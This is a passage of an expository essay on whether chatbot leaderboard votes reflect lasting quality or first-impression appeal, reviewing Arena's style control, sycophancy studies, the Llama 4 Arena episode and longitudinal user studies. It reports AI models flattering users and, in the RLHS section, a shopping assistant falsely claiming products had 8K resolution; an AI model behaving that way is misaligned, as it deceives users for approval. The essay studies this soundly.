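LMArena also argues that any larger boost must come from real improvements to the model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, adds that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is right if votes measure only quality. But while new votes remove the effect of luck, they don't remove the effect of appeal, because the new voters also judge on a first impression.

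Companies also select among a chatbot's individual answers. Many train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It proves that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a chatbot agree with a user's mistake more often if answers that agree with the mistake are over-represented among the highest scores.

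A small bias can grow quickly this way. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and an agreeing answer beats an otherwise equal correction in 60% of votes. If sixteen answers compete in a knockout, with one vote on each pair, the winner will agree with the mistake about 35% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. So selection amplifies whatever preference the scores contain, and on most of these questions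 the scores favored the replies that corrected the mistake.

### Choices that conflict with considered preferences

The two-part model doesn't explain why people would choose something they later like less. They may be giving in to temptation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, even though the guest would rather have the bowl taken away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

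In their model, a person scrolling through posts or videos has two selves. The considered self knows what the person wants from the visit. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, and if that item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without deciding to. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
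- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items, each of which costs W. For a person who decides to visit,

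session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform sees the session length but not the benefit. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

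In both the second and third rows, sessions grow from two items to three, but the person ends up better off in one and worse off in the other. Even a platform that sincerely wants happy users can't use session lengths to distinguish these changes, however many sessions it records. If it keeps making content more moreish, sessions get longer until a visit is worth nothing to the person. After another small increase in moreishness, the person stops visiting.

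Choices can still be useful evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. When moreish content is also more valuable, length and benefit rise together up to a point. To find out which case applies, a platform needs other evidence, such as surveys after a session, how often people come back, or how many leave when it suggests a break.

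Users may also have to correct the platform themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music at work and uses a music service that profits from longer listening. If distracting songs keep this listener listening twice as long as calm ones, the service will keep recommending them unless the listener plays them less than half as often. Chatbot voters could similarly vote against flattery they enjoy, but only if they notice it.

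The model of two selves applies less directly to an Arena vote than to a video feed, because nothing plays automatically and the voter has to stop and choose. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a person picks the next video from several previews. Having to choose interrupts the impulse to keep watching, but an attractive preview can trigger a new impulse.

Only some mistaken votes involve conflicting preferences. A voter who enjoys flattery but would prefer criticism on reflection is like the guest with the chips, and more reflection may help. Someone who votes for a confident answer containing an invented fact has only one preference, for a correct answer, but doesn't know that this answer is wrong and needs more information.

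### Does a chatbot vote resemble a sip?

The main argument for the analogy is timing. A reader can see at once that an answer is friendly, confident and neatly arranged, but may take a week to discover that the hotel it recommended has closed or that its code fails on unusual input. If the reader votes before then, the vote reflects the answer's appeal but not its undiscovered errors. This problem is smaller in a cola taste test, because a sip contains the same liquid as the rest of the can.

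*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Its evidence is Singh and colleagues' work on private testing and unequal access to Arena's data. Those practices may make the ranking unfair, but they don't show that voters would change their minds after longer use.

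One objection is that people may have finished with an answer by the time they vote. Someone who wanted a synonym or a bedtime story won't use the answer again, so its appeal has no chance to fade. Most Arena conversations end after one turn, but that doesn't prove that people had finished with the answers, since a person can ask one question about a contract and depend on the answer for years.

Voters also write their own questions, which should help them recognise a useful answer. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who wrote a mistake into a question probably believes it. They didn't test this. Voters could be better than outsiders at judging relevance and still be worse at judging answers that repeat their own mistakes.

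Some answers are easy to check before voting. A voter can run a short program, count the lines of a sonnet or substitute a solution back into an equation. On these tasks, voters can see an answer's errors at the same time as its appeal, so their votes should be a better guide to lasting quality.

Voters also seem to reward substance. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that Arena voters tended to prefer answers from models with high scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's estimated gain from newer models between 2024 and 2025 to greater intelligence, and the rest to features such as tone, readability and formatting. The share due to intelligence was 71% for coding but a little over half for practical guidance.

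All the estimates come from immediate votes, so they measure what attracts voters, not how long the attraction lasts. The remaining share therefore isn't a measure of temporary appeal. A clear table can be as useful on the hundredth day as on the first, and a high test score doesn't guarantee that people will stay satisfied.

Finally, repeated exposure can raise liking, as it did for unfamiliar green tea. If people grow fonder of model A's warm tone, the tone's appeal might rise from 60 points to 90, which would raise A's share of the vote against model B from 54% to 59%. Familiarity could equally favour B, if people find it curt at first but later appreciate how quickly they can read its answers. We can't tell from the food trials which is more likely, because a chatbot's tone has no equivalent of sugar or fullness.

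### Predictions for chatbot data

In the most direct test, some people would vote immediately and others would vote on the same answers after acting on them. If the analogy holds, the delayed votes should shift towards the answer with less appeal, and the shift should be larger for travel plans than for arithmetic. In the example of models A and B, a study with about 530 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the change from 54% to 46%. If it found no shift, A's early lead would probably reflect quality.

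Researchers could also give people one chatbot for a month, randomly varying its tone or formatting while holding its information constant. If a feature wins first votes but makes no difference to satisfaction after a month, it appeals only on first impression. If it raises satisfaction throughout the month, Arena is right to rank chatbots higher for it.

Session records could be used for a test based on the work of Kleinberg and colleagues. If a company changes its chatbot in a way that wins more votes, and people then have longer conversations but come back less often or report more regret, that would suggest the change increased the chatbot's moreishness. If people have longer conversations, visit more often and report higher satisfaction, that would count against the analogy.

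The selection arithmetic predicts that models chosen from many variants will fall further after long use than models a company entered only once. To rule out luck, researchers would have to measure the early lead with new votes collected after the choice. The theory also predicts that reversals will occur mainly between models a few dozen points apart. Frequent reversals across gaps of 200 points would mean that the theory greatly underestimates appeal, or that one number can't describe how different people judge a chatbot.

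Arena's text and agent rankings order models differently. In November 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking but came fourth in the Agent Arena ranking. In that week's rankings, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh on text and first among agents. This could be because text votes reflect first impressions while agent rankings reflect completed work, but the two rankings also involve different tasks, and a model may be better at one kind. To separate these explanations, Arena could ask people to vote on an agent's work when they first see it and again after they have used it.

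## What records of chatbot votes reward

A first impression can distort a ranking only if voters respond to something besides quality. Arena and its competitors have large collections of votes and the text of the answers, so researchers can check what the winning answers have in common. Presentation affects votes in all of these collections, but whether length helps and how much voters reward flattery vary from one collection to another.

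### How style control works

Winning answers tend to be longer, but this doesn't prove that voters like length, because better models may also write more. Arena uses a method called style control to separate the effect of style from that of model quality. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method with four features: the number of tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text in each answer.

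For every vote, the method first compares the two answers on each feature:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the combined length makes the same difference in length count for more between short answers. A 40-token answer scores 0.33 against a 20-token one, while a 520-token answer scores 0.02 against a 500-token one. LMSYS then normalises the scores to put the four features on a common scale.

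The next step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise uses only the gap between two models' strengths:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × heading difference + γ₃ × list difference + γ₄ × bold difference

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the four γ values together. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which predict how the models would do if their answers had the same style features.

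Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 rating points, and A's answers are usually one unit longer on the normalised scale. LMSYS estimated γ, the coefficient for length, at 0.249, so the extra length adds 43 points to A's lead. Adjusting for length leaves a lead of 27 points, or 54% of votes.

The other features mattered much less than length, with coefficients of 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text, or between 3 and 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

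In 2024 the adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

LMSYS acknowledged that style control can't prove why people vote as they do. A step-by-step answer to a maths problem is longer and also more likely to be right. Style control may then attribute part of the benefit of the reasoning to length, and penalise models for being thorough. The adjusted ranking is better than the unadjusted one if voters like length for its own sake, but worse if they like what the extra words contain.

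### Tone, emoji and position

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression. An AI model sorted the answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time.

These percentages partly reflect which models write cheerfully. Voters seem to like a friendly answer, but in the regression, tone had a much smaller effect than length, with a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone and 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004, or less than one rating point.

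Voters didn't always prefer the friendlier answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asked when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot called the question nonsense. Voters may prefer bluntness when it is justified, though such answers are probably too rare to say much about.

LMArena planned to add this adjustment to all its text categories, but Arena's changelog has no entry for it up to late October 2026. Arena does publish its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there.

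Arena uses the same method to correct for bias towards the left-hand answer in converted direct chats, but the changelog doesn't give the size of that bias.

### Two datasets that disagree about length

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes inside a chat application. People talk to a model they have chosen, and the application occasionally offers a side-by-side comparison of an answer from that model and one from a rival, without naming either. This is closer to ordinary use than a visit to Arena, since the person is already in the middle of a conversation.

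An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are extreme cases, because 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, and the percentages don't adjust for which models write longer answers. Scale AI ran a regression that does adjust for this and still found that people preferred longer answers and more formatting.

In the regression, people also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Slower models may also give better answers in ways the regression doesn't account for.

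These preferences affected the ranking. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* came to a different conclusion about length. The project had 23,707 participants from the UK and US by June 2026. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice, compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction and trust, and picks an overall winner. Prolific used an AI judge to score the conversations for features such as verbosity, sycophancy and whether the model achieved the user's goal.

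Prolific sorted some of the votes into two kinds. In a "taste win", the more effective answer wins without being wordier or more flattering. In a "cheap win", a less effective answer wins while being wordier or more flattering. There were 2.49 taste wins for every cheap win.

That ratio probably leaves out most votes. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9%. It also reports that the lead of taste wins over cheap wins shrank from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. If the surface-feature share refers to cheap wins, taste and cheap wins together make up only about a quarter of votes, and the ratio between them was below 2 to 1 in 2026. Prolific explains the change by saying that models have become more alike in substance, so surface differences decide more contests.

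The table converts the main estimates into rating points. Both analyses adjust for each model's overall strength. The Arena rows are based on the assumption that LMSYS normalised its features by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

| Votes | Feature | Effect of one standard deviation more | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | Length in tokens | +43 points | 56% |
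| Arena, 2024 | Lists | +5 points | 51% |
| HUMAINE, to June 2026 | Achieving the user's goal | +43 points | 56% |
| HUMAINE, to June 2026 | Sycophancy | +20 points | 53% |
| HUMAINE, to June 2026 | Verbosity | −7 points | 49% |

### Why the results on length differ

Adjusting for model strength doesn't explain the disagreement, because both LMSYS and Prolific did it. LMSYS found a large reward for length, while Prolific found a small penalty for verbosity.

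The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. LMSYS and Scale AI counted tokens, while Prolific used an AI judge to score verbosity, and a judge may rate a long answer as verbose only if it is longer than necessary. In Prolific's data, verbosity had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal (−0.02). Word count would probably have had a positive correlation, because an answer that covers more usually needs more words. All three datasets are therefore consistent with people liking complete answers and disliking padding.

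The design of the studies may matter too. Most Arena voters read one pair of answers, while HUMAINE participants hold a conversation with each model. Someone who has read several long replies may be less impressed by length. Judging separate aspects of a model could also change which model people choose, just as writing down reasons changed people's choices in the poster experiment.

The participants also differ. Showdown's users have a median age of 31, 89% have a college degree, and about a third live in Asia, while Prolific recruits from the general population of the UK and US. But Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judge. Unless people in those two countries are unusually alike, the difference in participants is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

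Scale AI and Prolific both sell human-feedback services, so each has a reason to present its participants' votes as a good guide to quality. Both companies withhold the underlying records from outsiders to prevent developers from training models on them. Only Prolific can therefore run the simplest test, which is to repeat its analysis with token counts.

Using votes that Arena has made public, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of 98,000 battles from 11 simple features, including length, formatting and hedging, without using the meaning of the text. Given one random win and one random loss, the resulting model gave the win a higher score 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor.

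Liu then looked only at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, which suggests that much of its apparent effect came from stronger models writing longer answers. Paragraphs and bullet points became relatively more important.

Liu concludes from this that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". That is too strong, because scores based on style features were higher for the win only 58.5% of the time in these close contests. Liu stresses that this was better than the 53% from knowing which models were competing. But Liu had selected pairs of models with nearly equal win rates, so knowing which models were competing was bound to help little.

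### Flattery in votes and training data

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mainly by checking whether a model would agree with a false statement. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to social sycophancy, in which a model protects users' self-image even when there is no fact to get wrong. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend that they were broke. GPT-4o replies that the behaviour seems to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

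The researchers tested 11 models. The models offered emotional validation in 72% of their answers to requests for advice, compared with 22% for people answering the same kinds of question. When the researchers presented the two sides of a personal conflict separately, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong in 48% of cases, although a person with consistent standards would have supported only one.

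Cheng and colleagues also examined preference datasets, the collections of paired answers and human choices that companies use in training, and found that they reward social sycophancy. A model trained on them could therefore become more flattering even if no one at the company wants that. But some validation is appropriate, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and a person in distress may benefit from it long after reading the answer.

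Prolific also found that participants favoured sycophantic answers. An answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic had 1.33 times the odds of winning in the raw data, and 1.12 times after adjustment for each model's strength. Sycophancy barely correlated with achieving the user's goal, so it wasn't a sign of better answers. Participants slightly favoured unfounded confidence over appropriate caution as well.

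The drop from 1.33 to 1.12 after adjusting for model strength suggests that models which flatter more also tend to win more for other reasons. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, which seems backwards. If the flattering models were weak, they would lose more often for other reasons, and adjusting for strength would increase the estimated reward for flattery. The adjusted figure is the better estimate under either explanation.

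Liu found no significant effect of sycophancy on Arena, but measured it with a simple text feature that may miss subtle flattery. Arena's questions may also leave less room for flattery. LMArena classed 26% of its new prompts in 2025 as coding and 7% as maths, where a compliment doesn't make a wrong answer correct. Personal advice, which Cheng and colleagues studied, offers many more opportunities for flattery.

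Rewarding flattery can affect how models are trained even if it has little effect on their ranking. When Prolific removed the advantages models gained from sycophancy, verbosity and unfounded confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. The main change in the top ten was that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. The ranking would stay the same even if every model became equally more flattering. Prolific found no sign of this so far, since newer models in its data were no more sycophantic than older ones.

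### Doctors' preferences and safety

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts look past presentation, using 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers by more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically important failure.

The winning answers were longer, and the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, was not the safest. Clinicians gave it a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred. Across the twelve models with published scores, preference and harmlessness failures are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06).

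This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the models did not answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images of heart recordings, which produced very high failure rates, while others received only text. A model could therefore look less safe because it got harder cases.

The individual votes avoid this problem, since both answers respond to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues had full ratings for 5,168 comparisons. In 54%, the clinician chose the answer they had rated more harmless. The two answers tied on harmlessness in 42%, and the clinician chose the less harmless one in 4%. So when clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the more harmless answer about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is 97%.

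In many of these comparisons, the doctor considered both answers equally safe, so something else decided the vote. The votes therefore don't show that doctors prefer unsafe answers. The clinicians' overall preferences may also have influenced their ratings, which would make the agreement look closer than it is. Neither the vote nor the rating would reflect a dangerous error that the doctor didn't notice.

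Elhassan and colleagues found that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) explained the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with scores of 0.588 and 0.551 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit. But completeness is more than a surface feature in medicine, because an answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is less safe. Using all the features together raised the score only to 0.731, so the two sets overlap a great deal.

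The study also reports that longer answers failed on harmlessness about 50% of the time, compared with 23% for shorter ones. Both figures are higher than any single model's published failure rate, so they must come from a different subset of the data or a different definition of failure. Harder cases may also require longer answers, so the result is poor evidence that length itself is dangerous.

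### Llama 4 and private testing

A company that knows what voters like can build a model to win their votes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Arena. This model differed from the version of Maverick that people could download. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

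LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for style and sentiment later that month, the experimental model dropped. This is good evidence that the model's presentation helped it win votes. It doesn't show that people would have become less satisfied with the model over time, because nobody tracked them after they voted.

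Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants before the release. They objected that testing many variants lets a company pick one that scored well by luck, and that frequent testing also gives companies more data about what Arena's voters ask and prefer. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

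To find out how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions. This shows that companies can train for this kind of test, but not whether the model's answers to those questions became more useful in a lasting way, more appealing to judges at first impression, or both.

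Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They disclosed this and shared their recommendations with Arena before publishing. They wanted Arena to publish the score of every private variant and to limit the number of variants per company at a time, for example to three.

Arena maintains that any boost from testing is small and fades as new votes arrive. Its policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several unreleased variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a model. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also requires ranked models to be publicly available, which addresses the problem with Llama 4, and keeps a public list of retired models.

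### Completeness and later regret

Style control can't show whether voters are wrong to prefer longer answers. Suppose someone asks how to remove a damaged screw, and one answer gives a single method while a longer one adds a second in case the first fails. The voter may prefer the longer answer at once and be even happier with it an hour later. If the longer answer only repeats the first method in different words, the voter may still choose it but later regret the extra reading. Both votes raise the estimated reward for length by the same amount.

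A randomised trial could show whether length or formatting causes people to vote for an answer, though it would still measure only their first reaction. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

The published records contain almost nothing about what happened after each vote. LMArena's release of 140,000 votes includes the conversation, the result, counts of style features and a session identifier. The main fields it lists do not show whether the voter used the answer, and researchers cannot use them to follow a voter from one session to another.

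Later votes in the same conversation are the closest available record of longer use. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse after the first vote in a session, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The site drew new models after every vote, so this small apparent preference reversal did not come from voters growing tired of Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was much smaller when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model. The models probably differed in how well they continued a conversation that another model had started.

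Prolific asks participants how likely they would be to use the winner again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 when the winner was better all round, and 4.27 when it was worse on at least one of the four aspects. So some votes reflect more enthusiasm than others, which a simple count of wins ignores. But these ratings are predictions made just after the comparison, and Kahneman and Snell found that people were poor at predicting how their own tastes would change. Prolific would have to ask participants again later to learn whether they went back to the model and were glad they had.

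## Studies that follow chatbot users past the first answer

Researchers who want to learn whether people stay satisfied with a chatbot have to ask them again after they have seen how its advice turned out, finished a long conversation or used it for weeks. Several teams have done this since 2025. Their studies are the closest chatbot equivalent of a home-use test, although most had people rate one chatbot at a time instead of choosing between two.

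Opinions changed in most of these studies, but not every change is a preference reversal, because users can come to like an early favourite less and still rank it first.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built two shopping assistants from the same small model, Llama-3-8B. They trained one to earn good ratings at the end of a conversation, as companies usually do when they train on human feedback, and the other to earn good ratings after the shopper had seen how the purchase turned out. An AI model played the shopper during training, and real people used the assistants only in the final test.

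That test had 200 participants, half using each assistant. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the assistant about the feature or the price, and then decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

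The researchers also scored how well each shopper had done. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, with less for overpaying.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopper's average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
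| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows a tie, because a gap of 0.05 points is well within chance for groups of 100. In the second row, the assistant trained on immediate ratings was rated clearly lower. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random user of that assistant would have given a higher rating than a random user of the other 51% of the time before the outcome and 29% of the time after it. On Arena's scale, that is a change from a 10-point lead to a 157-point deficit. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a preference reversal between two chatbots, but the first ratings would have given a company no good reason to choose either assistant.

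Training on immediate ratings can teach an assistant to tell shoppers what they want to hear. The team also trained an older model, Llama-2-7B, this way, and in one example it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none on the list did. In the test with real people, shoppers who used the more truthful assistant gave first ratings that correlated significantly with how well they did, but there was no significant correlation for those who used the other assistant. Immediate ratings can therefore be useful evidence, but mainly when the chatbot is honest.

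Participants gave the two ratings only minutes apart, and the purchases were imaginary. Liang and colleagues also chose a task in which the assistant has access to the decisive fact and the shopper cannot check it. The experiment is good evidence that hidden errors can overturn a first judgment, but it does not show how often ordinary conversations contain such errors or whether people tire of a chatbot's manner.

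### Ratings over a whole conversation

Some answers look worse at first because they prepare for a better result later. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce such answers. For each possible reply, a second AI model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score combined how well the task went and how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write.

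In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes the code at once, assuming that the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words. CollabLLM first asks what the user wants. The code scored higher when an AI judge rated only the immediate reply, but the questions scored higher when the simulated continuation was rated, because the assumptions turned out to be wrong. This reversal comes from a single example that involved no human opinions.

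Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three unnamed assistants: the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns, and conversations averaged 28 minutes, including breaks. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, and rated the document and the whole experience at the end.

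CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. About 57% of its users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. CollabLLM's users also took 10.4% less time than users of the ordinary model, and 15.6% less than users of the model with instructions to ask questions, many of which were unnecessary.

Ratings of the ordinary model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose, so a short test would have understated CollabLLM's advantage. These results don't show a preference reversal, because no participant rated an assistant after a single reply or compared two assistants.

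Many Arena voters judge after one turn, when CollabLLM may have only asked a question. They would sometimes be right to mark it down, because a clarifying question doesn't help someone whose own question was already clear. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. But it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16%.

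### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

The strongest evidence on chatbot use over several weeks comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial.

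The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. To set the warmth, they adjusted the model's internal activity by a measured amount, which is harder for a user to override than a written instruction. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100.

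In the first session, people rated the two warm versions 11 points higher than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the cold versions more, much as tea drinkers grew to like less sweet tea.

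The warm versions' extra appeal faded over the month but did not reverse. In terms of the two-part model, a little over a third of it remained at the end. If the trend had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but opinions may well have levelled off first.

By contrast, participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between these ratings did not change significantly over the month. This suggests that people can judge the usefulness of a chatbot's answers separately from its charm, even on the first day.

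People liked the moderately warm version best and the warmest one less. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to the best-liked level of warmth.

### Does the wish to continue outlast the liking?

Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something while enjoying it less.

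One measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad participants felt when conversations ended. Users of the warm versions averaged 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale. Sadness rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it rose faster with warmer versions. At the end, users of the warm versions also rated their wish for future AI companionship nearly 6 points higher. Among a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, warmth had no significant effect on that wish a month later.

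Over the month of conversations, warmth had no detectable effect on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. It improved people's mood just after a conversation, but by less as the weeks passed. People also felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with warmer versions.

On average, participants' wish to continue outlasted their liking for the chatbot, but the evidence for a serious split between the two is modest. Engagement with the warm versions fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month. The sadness and the wish for companionship were also self-reported. To check behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, with no significant difference between the warm and cold versions.

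Participants also varied in ways the averages don't show. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of them, but for 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would put one more person in this group.

One ranking in the trial probably reversed, though it compared conversation topics rather than chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss UK politics. Emotional conversations started out 2.6 points more engaging but lost about 0.22 points per session relative to political ones. At that rate, they fell behind around the thirteenth session and finished about 1.6 points lower. The final gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the example shows how a steady relative decline can reverse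 a small early lead within a month.

### Use can create a preference

A delayed vote has its own problem, because using a chatbot may change what a person wants from one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in people who wanted to talk about a recent emotional experience.

In two experiments, participants first said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other and asked which they would choose next time. Among the 944 people analyzed, 70% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

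Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But comparing each group's answers with its original choices suggests a different emphasis.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the conversation | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and then wanted a human again. In that group, the majority choice changed from AI to human after five minutes. This is a kind of preference reversal, since the first choice was based on expectation and the second on experience. But the choice was between a machine and a person, and each participant had tried only one of them.

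The team's longer study, with OpenAI, is closer to a home-use test. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

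The share of people who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. The AI share rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics. All three groups used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference between them.

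More participants chose humans than the AI throughout the month, but the AI's appeal did not fade. The result resembles the repeated-exposure effect, though the study measured whom people would choose, not how satisfied they were or whom they later turned to in real life. The final analysis included fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked talking to a chatbot every day were probably more likely to drop out.

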